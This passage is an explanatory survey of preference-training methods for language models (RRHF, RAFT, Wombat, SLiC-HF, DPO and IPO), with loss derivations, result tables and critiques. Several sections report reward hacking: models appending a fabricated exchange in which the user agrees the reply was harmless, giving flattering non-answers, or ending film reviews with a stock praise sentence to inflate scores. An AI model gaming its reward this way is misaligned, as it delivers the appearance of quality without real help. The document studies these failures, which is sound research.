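Yuan and colleagues call RRHF a best-of-n learner for this reason. (Their equation takes the maximum after averaging, which would mean only that the model matches the best single source of responses, but their data support the stronger statement given here.) Best-of-n sampling improves a chatbot's answers without training it. The chatbot generates n replies to each question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This requires generating n times as many replies for every question. RRHF uses the extra replies only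 during training, and afterwards the model writes a single reply of about the same quality.

The pattern also implies that a model trained on a fixed set of responses will not do much better than the best of them. One way to raise this limit is to have the tuned model write a new set and train again, as in the last two rows of the table. Those results fall well short of the best training response, by 0.19 and 0.29 points. The models had learned to follow their own reply with an invented exchange in which the assistant asks whether the reply was harmless and helpful, and the human agrees. The reward model scored this highly. This probably explains the gap, because Yuan and colleagues cut every output after the first reply for the final test, but not when scoring the training responses. Without the cut, the test scores were again close to the training maximum.

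### What happened with online sampling

The cheating became much worse when RRHF sampled replies from the model during training, updating the sampling model every 32 steps. This variant needed the reward model throughout training to score the new replies. The mean reward rose quickly to 0.34, far above any other result in the experiments. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose from about 15 to 64.

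The replies were friendly but did not answer the question. The model thanked the user, said it was glad to have helped and offered more help. Interpreted under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward scores predict that people would prefer these replies to those of the ordinary RRHF model about four times out of five.

Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the reward to −0.86 and perplexity to 20. This was the best result without obvious reward hacking, better than PPO and every offline version of RRHF. The penalty required a reference model and a coefficient to tune, both of which RRHF was designed to avoid. Yuan and colleagues accept that online sampling may have a higher upper limit, and recommend the offline version for groups with limited computing resources.

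They found the same problem on an easier task, in which GPT-2 completed film reviews and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. SFT scored 0.539, PPO 0.796 and offline RRHF 0.861. Online RRHF reached 0.990 by ending very different reviews with "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone." Perplexity did not reveal the problem here because the stock sentence is fluent; it stayed at 32, the same as for offline RRHF. With a KL penalty, online RRHF scored 0.635 and PPO 0.626.

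Offline training therefore partly replaced a KL penalty, because it trained the model only on responses that existed beforehand, most of which were sensible. This protection depends on the quality of the responses and their ranking, since a bad response that the reward model ranks first becomes the target for SFT.

### Wombat

The experiments so far relied on a fairly weak reward model. To make a general chatbot, Yuan and colleagues replaced it with ChatGPT. They took the 52,000 prompts that Stanford had used for Alpaca and collected five responses to each: two from ChatGPT, one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one from LLaMA and one from Alpaca. ChatGPT then graded each response from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of the four grades determined the ranking. The grades were in a usable format for about 46,000 prompts.

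Training Alpaca with RRHF on this data took four hours on eight A100 GPUs and produced Wombat-7B. According to the model card by Alibaba DAMO Academy and Tsinghua University (2023), it was released on 13 April, two days after the paper, for research use only. The card describes ChatGPT as a proxy for human preferences. No person ranked the responses, so "human feedback" only loosely describes Wombat's training.

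Wombat scored 616 points to Alpaca's 567 on 80 test questions. It also beat a version of Alpaca trained on ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts, 612 to 574. It lost to ChatGPT, 548 to 669, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to Wombat's weak logical reasoning.

The paper takes the second comparison as proof that RRHF easily outperforms SFT, which goes too far. Wombat started from Alpaca and so had an extra stage of training. It was also trained with the best of five responses, while the other model had only one. Either advantage could explain some of the lead. The sample answers in the paper also show the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model. Asked to introduce wombats, Wombat placed them in New Zealand, where they do not live. Asked to teach a child to add 6 and 7 without giving the answer, it began by suggesting that they count up to 13.

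### RAFT: keeping only the best response

If RRHF mostly learns from the best of n, a simpler method might do as well: throw the other responses away. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proposed this in the same month. RAFT stands for "reward ranked fine-tuning", and it repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample K responses to each from the current model.
2. Score the responses with a reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
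3. Fine-tune the model on the responses kept, using the ordinary SFT loss.

If the only goal were to maximize reward, the ideal model would give all its probability to the highest-scoring response. Searching every possible response is infeasible, but the best of K samples approximates the highest-scoring one. Fine-tuning on these best samples improves the model, so the best of its next K samples should score higher. Repeating the process is meant to let the model improve beyond the limit imposed by a fixed set of responses.

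Because sampling, scoring and training are separate steps, a developer needs to load only one model at a time. RAFT can also include a KL penalty without changing the training step. The developer subtracts the penalty from each response's reward before choosing the best one, so a high-scoring response can be rejected if it has become much more probable than it was under the reference model.

Dong and colleagues also tested their method, RAFT, with LLaMA-7B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies and trained their own reward model, which agreed with the human labels 75.5% of the time. RAFT reached a mean reward of 2.294, compared with 2.077 for PPO. These scores cannot be compared with RRHF's −1.03, which came from a different reward model.

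RAFT also produced text that its reward model overrated. In an earlier version of the paper, Dong and colleagues describe film-review models that, once their reward was high enough, answered most prompts with "it is a great film and I highly recommend it", almost the same words that online RRHF had learned to write. Because the tasks were the same and both methods trained on fresh samples, the similarity is better evidence about sentiment classifiers than about either loss. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, which appeared at a conference in 2024, argues more broadly that always taking the best of n responses relies too heavily on the reward model and encourages this kind of exploitation.

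Dong and colleagues call RRHF independent, concurrent work in a similar spirit, and describe it as fine-tuning on the high-reward subset of responses from many sources. This description omits the ranking loss, the main difference between RRHF and RAFT. The ranking loss directly lowers the probability of a bad response whenever the model ranks it too high, whereas RAFT can lower it only by making good responses more likely. RRHF lost 0.11 points when tested without its ranking loss, a setup close to a single round of RAFT. This suggests that keeping the worse responses helps, but it doesn't show how RRHF would compare with many rounds of RAFT.

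Because RAFT is simpler, it works with any model that can generate samples and learn from examples, whereas RRHF has to compute the probability of every response. An early version of the RAFT paper applied the method to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Given the prompt "monet style cat", the original model usually left out the cat, but the tuned model included it.

RAFT is also close to reinforcement learning. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that RAFT is equivalent to a variant of REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, with a reward of 1 for the responses kept and 0 for the rest. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found RAFT competitive on reasoning problems with PPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method without PPO's value model. It recommends RAFT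 as a baseline and suggests that future work look for more principled ways to learn from bad responses.

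## 17 May 2023: SLiC-HF applies Google's calibration loss to human preferences

Five weeks after RRHF, Zhao and colleagues at Google returned to SLiC, their 2022 calibration method, and replaced similarity to a reference text with human preference. They never revised the SLiC-HF paper, which doesn't mention RRHF, although the two losses are closely related. They trained summarizers on OpenAI's Reddit TL;DR data, whereas Yuan and colleagues had trained chatbots. OpenAI had released the summaries its PPO model wrote, so Zhao and colleagues could compare SLiC-HF with PPO without running PPO themselves.

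### The loss

SLiC-HF learns from one pair of summaries at a time. With y₊ for the preferred summary, y₋ for the other one and y_ref for a target text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y_- \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x).$$

The first term is the rank loss, which did best of the four losses in the 2022 experiments. Unlike RRHF's loss, it includes a margin, δ. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the loss reaches zero when the model gives the preferred summary about 2.7 times the probability of the other.

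SLiC-HF also differs from RRHF by using the sequence log-likelihood without length normalization. In the example about whitening a shirt, "Try baking soda" had a log-likelihood of −4.02 and the six-token response −5.50. If people prefer baking soda, the loss is zero because it leads by 1.48, more than the margin of 1. If they prefer the six-token response, which starts behind only because it is longer, the loss is 1 + 5.50 − 4.02 = 2.48.

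The second term is the SFT loss on the target text, weighted by λ. As in SLiC, it keeps the model near its starting point, and unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't require a reference model in memory. The target can be the human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples.

### Where the pairs come from

The direct form of SLiC-HF uses OpenAI's human comparisons unchanged as its training pairs. This is almost as simple as SFT, because it doesn't require training a reward model or sampling any text. But the summaries may be unlike anything Google's model would write. Stiennon and colleagues report that more than two-fifths of the comparisons for their final reward models include the summary by the post's author, and the rest compare one OpenAI model's output with another's.

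The sample-and-rank form uses the human comparisons to train a judge, and then applies the judge to the model's own summaries. The SFT model writes eight summaries of each post, by random sampling from its more probable tokens. The judge is a second language model, and Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds:

- **A reward model** reads the post and one summary, and outputs the word "Good" or "Bad". Its training examples come from splitting each human comparison in two, with the preferred summary labelled "Good" and the other "Bad". The probability it gives to "Good" serves as the summary's score. Training pairs are then drawn at random from the scored summaries.
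- **A ranking model** reads the post and two summaries together, and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one. It orders the eight summaries in a knockout tournament of four matches, then two, then a final. Each match supplies one training pair, so eight summaries yield seven pairs.

The tournament takes seven matches, while comparing every summary with every other would take 28. It finds a winner but not a full ranking, since the best summary may eliminate the second-best in the first round. The loss function needs only pairs, so a full ranking is unnecessary.

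### Results on Reddit summaries

The summarizer was T5-large, an open Google model with 770 million parameters. Both judges were the 11-billion-parameter version of T5; smaller judges did not train reliably. To evaluate each method, Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to compare the trained summarizer's output with the summary by the post's author, and counted how often the summarizer's output won.

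| Training | Average words | Win rate against the author's summary |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| More SFT, on the preferred summaries in the human data | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| More SFT, on the best of 8 samples (reward model) | 27.7 | 63.2% |
| More SFT, on the best of 8 samples (ranking model) | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank (reward model) | 38.4 | 82.4% |
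| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank (ranking model) | 38.0 | 86.2% |

The authors' own summaries, which the SLiC-HF rows use as the target text, averaged 27.1 words. Using the best sample instead gave 85.5% with the ranking model and 83.5% with the reward model, so the method also works where no human-written answers exist.

Fine-tuning on the best of eight samples, which is essentially one round of RAFT, raised the win rate by 20 points, while training on pairs raised it by 41. RRHF's experiments had also suggested that the worse responses carry useful information, but the effect is much larger here. Part of the effect may be due to length, because the SLiC-HF summaries are about ten words longer.

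The ranking model's evaluation is also suspect, because the same model chose the training pairs for the best result. A human evaluation removes most of that doubt. For each of 100 posts, crowdworkers compared four summaries: the post author's, the SFT model's, one from the model fine-tuned on best samples, and one from SLiC-HF with the ranking model. They chose SLiC-HF's 73% of the time, the post author's 13%, and each of the others 5%. They also rated SLiC-HF's summaries as factually consistent with the post 96.6% of the time, compared with 94–95% for the rest. On ROUGE, however, SLiC-HF scored slightly lower than the SFT model.

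A larger summarizer did much better: with 11 billion parameters, SFT alone won 62.3% of the ranking model's comparisons and SLiC-HF won 96.1%. Drawing 64 samples per post instead of eight raised the small model's win rate only from 86.2% to 86.4%, whereas RRHF's reward tracked the best response available in training. This difference may be because RRHF always applied its SFT loss to the top-ranked response, while these SLiC-HF runs applied it to the human summary.

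### Why the direct form kept getting longer

The direct form nearly matched sample-and-rank in the table, but its summaries kept getting longer during training, even as the ranking loss fell as expected. Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to pick a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) at which the summaries were still moderate in length. The 82.9% therefore depended on a ranking model, which the direct form is meant to do without.

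Their explanation is that the human data consists of other models' summaries, which T5 would be unlikely to write itself. Training then adjusts the probabilities of unfamiliar texts and changes the model's own output only as a side effect. Sample-and-rank, which trains on the model's own summaries, converged reliably.

Zhao and colleagues did not test this hypothesis separately. The human labels probably contributed too. OpenAI's labelers tended to prefer longer summaries within the project's length limit, and the reward models learned and exaggerated this preference. When labelers made small edits that improved a summary while shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but OpenAI's larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A preference for length would explain why every version of SLiC-HF produced longer outputs than the SFT model, but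 not why only the direct form failed to stop.

On dialogue, the direct form did much worse. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, a later paper by the same team, used a separate language model to compare replies with the dataset's. The direct form's replies were judged better 15.7% of the time, compared with 30.7% for a close variant of sample-and-rank.

### The comparison with OpenAI's PPO model

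Zhao and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to compare their summaries with those of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter models from 2020:

| Google's model (770 million parameters) | OpenAI's model (6 billion) | Google preferred | Average words, Google / OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 56% | 23.7 / 24.6 |
| SLiC-HF with the reward model | PPO | 56% | 38.4 / 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF with the ranking model | PPO | 66% | 36.9 / 33.0 |

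Only the last result is statistically significant. In the first row, Google's SFT model leads OpenAI's by 56% to 44%, the same margin as in the second row, before either side had used any preference data. With a reward model as judge, SLiC-HF therefore gained about as much over SFT as PPO did, and the comparison gives no reason to think it better.

The 66% is stronger evidence, but the Google summaries were about four words longer. Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of their large PPO model's advantage over SFT on this task to its longer summaries. When Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, they found SLiC-HF and PPO similar in quality. The ranking model was also nearly twice the size of the reward model OpenAI used for PPO.

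This is also not a controlled test of the two algorithms. Zhao and colleagues did not run PPO themselves, because they considered it hard to implement and tune correctly. The two systems therefore differed in model design, pretraining and how they generated the final text, as well as in preference method. The results do support the paper's more modest description of SLiC-HF as a "competitive alternative" to PPO, and the SLiC-HF summarizer, which is about an eighth of the size, takes less compute to run.

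### What the method costs

The case for SLiC-HF rests as much on computational efficiency as on quality. In the table, p is the number of parameters in the model being trained, and the PPO column describes OpenAI's summarization run.

| | PPO | SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | SLiC-HF, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra models | reward, value, SFT | ranking | none |
| Sampled summaries | 1 million | 800,000 | none |
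| Memory for weights during training | 4p | p | p |
| Parameters updated per step | 2p | p | p |
| Summaries sampled and scored in parallel | one batch at a time | the whole training set | none |
| Reuse of the encoded post | no | yes | not applicable |

(The 800,000 looks like an undercount. Eight samples for each of the 123,169 posts that Zhao and colleagues mention would make about 985,000.)

SLiC-HF samples about as much text as PPO, but does all the sampling before training starts. Because the SFT model doesn't change during sampling, each machine can process a post once and reuse the result for all eight summaries, which saves a lot of computation when the post is much longer than its summary. Training steps then take about as long as in ordinary SFT.

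The memory figures leave out the judge, which SLiC-HF uses before training and can then unload. In these experiments the judge had 14 times as many parameters as the summarizer, so training and running it would have needed far more memory than the step covered by the table. A laboratory whose hardware could barely fit the summarizer could use the direct form, but not sample-and-rank with a judge this large. The fourfold saving is more useful when the model being trained is at least as large as the judge.

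### Pairwise ranking and pointwise reward

Zhao and colleagues also argue that SLiC-HF makes better use of the human labels. People compare two summaries because comparisons are more reliable than absolute ratings. PPO needs a score for each summary it generates, so RLHF has to convert the comparisons into scores, which adds noise. PPO's value model has an even harder task, because it must estimate how good a summary will be from its first few words. SLiC-HF only requires a judgment of which summary in a pair is better, and a ranking model can predict that directly.

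On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model matched the labelers' choices 73.2% of the time and the reward model 71.3%. Using the ranking model in training also gave better results than using the reward model, by about two points when selecting samples for SFT and by nearly four in SLiC-HF.

The 1.9-point gap is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by scoring summaries separately instead of comparing them, because the reward model was trained in an unusually crude way. It was trained to label the preferred summary in each pair "Good", even if both were bad. The usual Bradley–Terry loss avoids this by training only on the difference between two scores. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which used that loss, was about as accurate as their own 11-billion-parameter judges.

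A fairer test came a year later. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise model in SLiC-HF's "A" or "B" format, both from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and on the same data. Their accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, was:

| Category | Bradley–Terry | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Hard chat | 65.1% | 65.8% |
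| Safety | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reasoning (code and mathematics) | 86.4% | 94.7% |

The pairwise model was clearly better at reasoning and about equal elsewhere. Processing both answers together may help most when one contains a specific error that the other avoids, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Dong and colleagues still used the Bradley–Terry model to label their training data, because scoring n responses takes n runs of the model, while ranking them pairwise is more complicated. A score also makes it easy to subtract a penalty for length, which had become a problem in their early experiments.

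Developers still use both kinds of model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta uses pointwise scores for reinforcement learning, then compares each new version with the old one using both a pointwise and a pairwise model, which makes it harder for a version to pass by exploiting one model's flaws. Even so, one release won 70.7% of a reward model's comparisons on user conversations, while a measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning of overfitting.

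## 29 May 2023: DPO and the reward hidden in the model

Twelve days after SLiC-HF, Rafailov and five colleagues at Stanford published DPO. Like the previous two losses, DPO's takes a preferred and a rejected response and changes their log-likelihoods in opposite directions. RRHF and SLiC-HF took a ranking loss from summarization research and applied it to rankings from a new source. DPO instead starts from the objective of RLHF, the average reward minus a KL penalty, and uses algebra to remove the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

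### From the reward to the best policy

For a given prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

PPO searches for this policy by trial and error. If the policy can be any probability distribution at all, there is also an exact answer:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

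This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The products don't add up to one, so it divides each by their total, Z(x), called the partition function.

Suppose a model can give only three answers to the question about whitening a shirt, and β is 1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Best policy |
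|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking soda | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| Strong acid | 0.30 | −1 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Lemon juice | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.00 | | Z = 2.95 | 1.00 |

Lemon juice has the highest reward, but the best policy gives it only half the probability, because the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. With β = 0.5 the penalty is weaker and lemon juice gets 0.75. With β = 10 it gets 0.23, hardly more than in the reference model.

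The proof that no other policy does better takes two steps. Solving the formula for π_ref and substituting it into the objective turns the quantity in brackets into β log Z(x) − β log(π/π_r). Averaging over the policy's own responses then gives

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

The first part is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_r. In the example, the best policy has an average reward of 1.43 and a penalty of 0.35, which leaves 1.08, the logarithm of 2.95.

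This result was well known. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work, including a 2007 paper on robot control by Peters and Schaal and a 2019 reinforcement learning paper by Peng and colleagues. Researchers could write down the best policy but couldn't compute it, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens.

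### From the policy back to the reward

DPO avoids the sum by using the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \rho_r(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \rho_r = \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here ρ_r is a log-ratio, the change in a response's log-likelihood from the reference model to the best policy. So given the best policy for an unknown reward, we can recover each response's reward, up to a constant for the prompt, from how much that policy has changed the response's probability. For lemon juice, log(0.50/0.20) is 0.92, and adding log Z (1.08) gives the reward of 2.

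Z(x) is still in the equation, and still impossible to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_r(x,y_w) - \rho_r(x,y_l)]\big).$$

Everything on the right now comes from probabilities that language models can compute. The last step is to replace the unknown best policy π_r with the model in training, π_θ, and apply the usual loss for reward models:

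$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Minimizing this loss amounts to fitting a reward model whose rewards happen to be written in terms of the policy's probabilities. RLHF would then need a second stage to find the best policy for the fitted reward. In DPO that policy is π_θ, which training has already produced. (The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two responses, under the Plackett–Luce model.)

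### What each training step does

The loss for a pair needs four log-likelihoods, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its two in advance.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. In SLiC-HF, by contrast, the six-token response about the shirt started with a loss of 2.48 only because it was longer than "Try baking soda". If people prefer the six-token response, and training raises its log-likelihood from −5.50 to −4.50 while lowering the other's from −4.02 to −5.02, the log-ratios become 1 and −1. With β = 0.1, the difference in reward is 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.60.

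The gradient, which determines how each step changes the model's parameters, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where r̂ stands for β log(π_θ/π_ref). The part in square brackets raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The weight is the probability that the current model gives to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5. If the model puts the preferred response ahead by two points of reward, the weight falls to 0.12, and if it puts it behind by two points, the weight rises to 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model orders wrongly and gradually loses interest in the rest. A margin ranking loss does something similar with an on/off switch.

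The weight also takes the place of the KL penalty, because the reference model appears nowhere else in the gradient. A lead of two points means that the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has grown 55-fold since training began if β = 0.5, and almost 500-million-fold if β = 0.1. A larger β makes the weight shrink after a smaller change, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

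Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline without the weight, which maximized the log-likelihood of the preferred response and minimized the log-likelihood of the other. Asked to summarize a Reddit post about a woman who hadn't answered her boyfriend's texts, the resulting model wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over until it ran out of space. They attribute this to the unconstrained minimization. A log-likelihood has no lower limit, so training can always reduce this loss by making a bad response still less probable, regardless of the effect on the rest of the model's language.

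The DPO paper calls the baseline "unlikelihood" and cites Welleck and colleagues, which is a little unfair because their loss, −log(1 − p), levels off as p approaches zero and so lacks this flaw. RRHF and SLiC-HF lack it too, since their ranking losses stop pushing once a pair is in the right order with the required margin. The experiment is good evidence that a preference loss needs some limit on how far it pushes, but it is little help in judging whether DPO's limit is the best one.

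### A reward model inside the language model

Rafailov and colleagues call the quantity r̂ = β log(π_θ/π_ref) the implicit reward, and the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to it. Anyone with both models can use it to score any response, including one that neither model wrote.

The implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability, not the probability itself. Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to write a bad answer as a good one, and DPO cuts that ratio to 10. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the model is still ten times as likely to write the bad answer. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define DPO's accuracy by this change in the ratio and warn that high accuracy does not by itself mean the model generates better responses.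 RRHF's ranking test used the probabilities directly, so its accuracy figures measure something different from DPO's.

The implicit reward also has a fixed level for each prompt, which ordinary reward models lack. Rafailov and colleagues make this precise by sorting rewards into classes. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x).$$

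Equivalent rewards predict the same human choices, because f(x) cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. They also have the same best policy, because f(x) multiplies every response's weight and the partition function by the same factor. Human comparisons therefore can't be used to identify the true reward within a class, but we don't need to identify it to choose a policy.

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that every class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, and the appendix shows that it contains only one. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any member of the class gives this reward. In the shirt example, the rewards 1, −1 and 2 become −0.08, −2.08 and 0.92. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the new reward gives 0.46, 0.04 and 0.50, which already add up to one. DPO can therefore express any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can, even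 though it writes the reward in terms of a policy.

Rafailov and colleagues use the same algebra to suggest why PPO is unstable. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but without some such baseline the updates can be very noisy. PPO's value model can learn the baseline, but it is hard to train. Earlier projects instead subtracted the reward of one human-written answer, which amounts to estimating Z(x) from a single sample. DPO needs no baseline. This explanation of PPO's instability is plausible, but none of the experiments tests it in isolation.

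### What Theorem 1 leaves open

The theorem is about which rewards DPO can represent. It does not show that training on real data finds the right one, and the claim that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF holds only under several further conditions.

The reference model must give every response a nonzero probability, or the log-ratio is undefined. Language models meet this condition in theory because they give every token a nonzero probability.

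A harder condition to meet is that the policy can be any distribution. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, and changing them to raise one response's probability also changes the probabilities of thousands of others. According to Wills and colleagues' summary of *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), a restricted set of policies can prevent the implicit reward from matching the reward behind people's choices, even if those choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In RLHF a separate network estimates the reward, so the policy's limitations can't distort the estimate, though they still limit how well the policy can use it.

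The data must also cover the responses that matter. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the two responses in each pair. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, using a closely related loss, with three possible responses and data that compares only two of them. Any policy with the right ratio between those two minimizes the loss. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 give the same loss as 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91, although the second policy gives the response that nobody judged 91% of the time.

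Something similar can happen in language models. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes training in which the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, sometimes nearly all of it, while the ratio between them shifts in favor of the preferred one. The lost probability has to go to other text, which a reward model would at least score, though possibly badly.

In the ideal procedure, developers sample both responses from the reference model, and people compare them. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to reuse public datasets, whose responses came from other models. When the model behind a dataset was unavailable, they fine-tuned their own on the preferred responses and used it as the reference, so that the dataset's responses would be closer to what that model would generate.

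Finally, people's choices must fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose they prefer answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference then has a strength of 1 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other. In the model, this strength is the difference between the two answers' rewards, so A's reward must exceed C's by 2, which means people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no set of rewards fits their choices, even though they rank the three answers consistently.

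Wills and colleagues turn this mismatch into a measure called triangle-curl. They add up the log-odds around a triangle of three responses, square the sum and average over triangles. In the example, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and it would be zero if the Bradley–Terry model held. They prove that, when the preferences and scores stay within certain bounds, a positive triangle-curl sets a minimum gap between DPO's loss and the best achievable value. Neither a larger network nor more data can lower that minimum.

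RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model has the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer it to DPO. Azar and colleagues show that the two methods have the same optimal policy even when the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Their main objection to DPO applies when those rewards are infinite.

### The objection from unanimous labels

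In a paper posted in October 2023, Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a case in which DPO's KL penalty has no effect. If people always prefer one response to another, DPO can always reduce its loss by making the rejected response less probable, because the logistic function reaches 100% only when the difference in rewards is infinite. The optimal policy therefore gives the rejected response zero probability, however high the developer sets β, the strength of the penalty.

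Few preferences are unanimous, but many look unanimous in a small sample. If 80% of people would prefer a response, three labelers will all choose it about half the time. Preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, which always looks unanimous.

RLHF has the same flaw in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that the flaw matters less in practice because a separately trained reward model never reaches infinite rewards. Developers regularize that model to discourage extreme values, and it fits the labels imperfectly. The policy then trains on moderate rewards, for which the KL penalty still works. On this account, DPO loses a useful safeguard by removing the reward model.

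They trace the problem to the log-odds. Both DPO and RLHF in effect maximize the log-odds that people prefer the policy's response, and on that scale a rise from 98% to 99.25% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability itself. Writing h for the difference between the two log-ratios in DPO's loss, without the factor β, IPO's loss is

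$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

This gives the policy a finite target. With β = 0.1, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's should grow by a factor of e⁵, or 148, and further growth raises the loss. If a reference model gives two responses equal probability and people always prefer the first, DPO ends up giving the first a probability of 100%. IPO gives it 62% with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 0.1, so the developer's choice of β matters again.

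The supporting experiments are tiny. In one, the policy chose among three actions, and the data were three comparisons: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO put all its probability on action a at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong. Azar and colleagues also found that DPO gives zero probability to an action that never wins a comparison. They consider this the more common danger, because most possible responses appear rarely in a dataset, if at all.

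These results show where DPO ends up if training continues long enough. Each run had 18,000 steps with nine comparisons per step, so the policy saw each of its three comparisons about 54,000 times. A language model typically sees each pair only a few times. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the problem, and leave tests on language models to future work. A shared network also can't fit each label separately, as the policies in these runs could, which should make the infinite limit harder to reach, though only experiments can show how much harder.

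Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper, proposed a simple fix that keeps DPO's loss but assumes a small share of the labels are wrong. If that share is 10%, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of the two responses differ by log 9, about 2.2, instead of by infinity.

Later work supports the diagnosis more than it supports IPO as the solution. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on Anthropic's dialogues and tested them on largely unrelated common-sense and mathematics questions. Both DPO and IPO lowered the scores considerably. IPO limits the ratio between two responses in the data, but a model can stay within that limit and still change a great deal elsewhere. A version with an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model preserved its scores.

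*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) restores the reward model but still avoids reinforcement learning. It trains the policy so that differences in the policy's implicit reward match differences in an explicit reward model's scores, which are finite. It performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and better than both on biased data. This supports the argument that a separate reward model offers some protection, though mostly when the labels are poor.

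### Reward against distance on film reviews

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task where they could measure the true reward. GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, completed the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each completion was. The preference data marked the higher-scoring completion in each pair as preferred, so the classifier's score was the reward that the methods were supposed to recover.

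A high reward alone would prove little, since online RRHF had achieved one on the same kind of task by using a stock sentence. Rafailov and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence from the reference model. They made 22 training runs, varying the setting that controls how far each method lets the model move from the reference. For example, they used four values of β for DPO and four KL targets for PPO. Every 100 steps, they plotted the model's average reward against its KL divergence.

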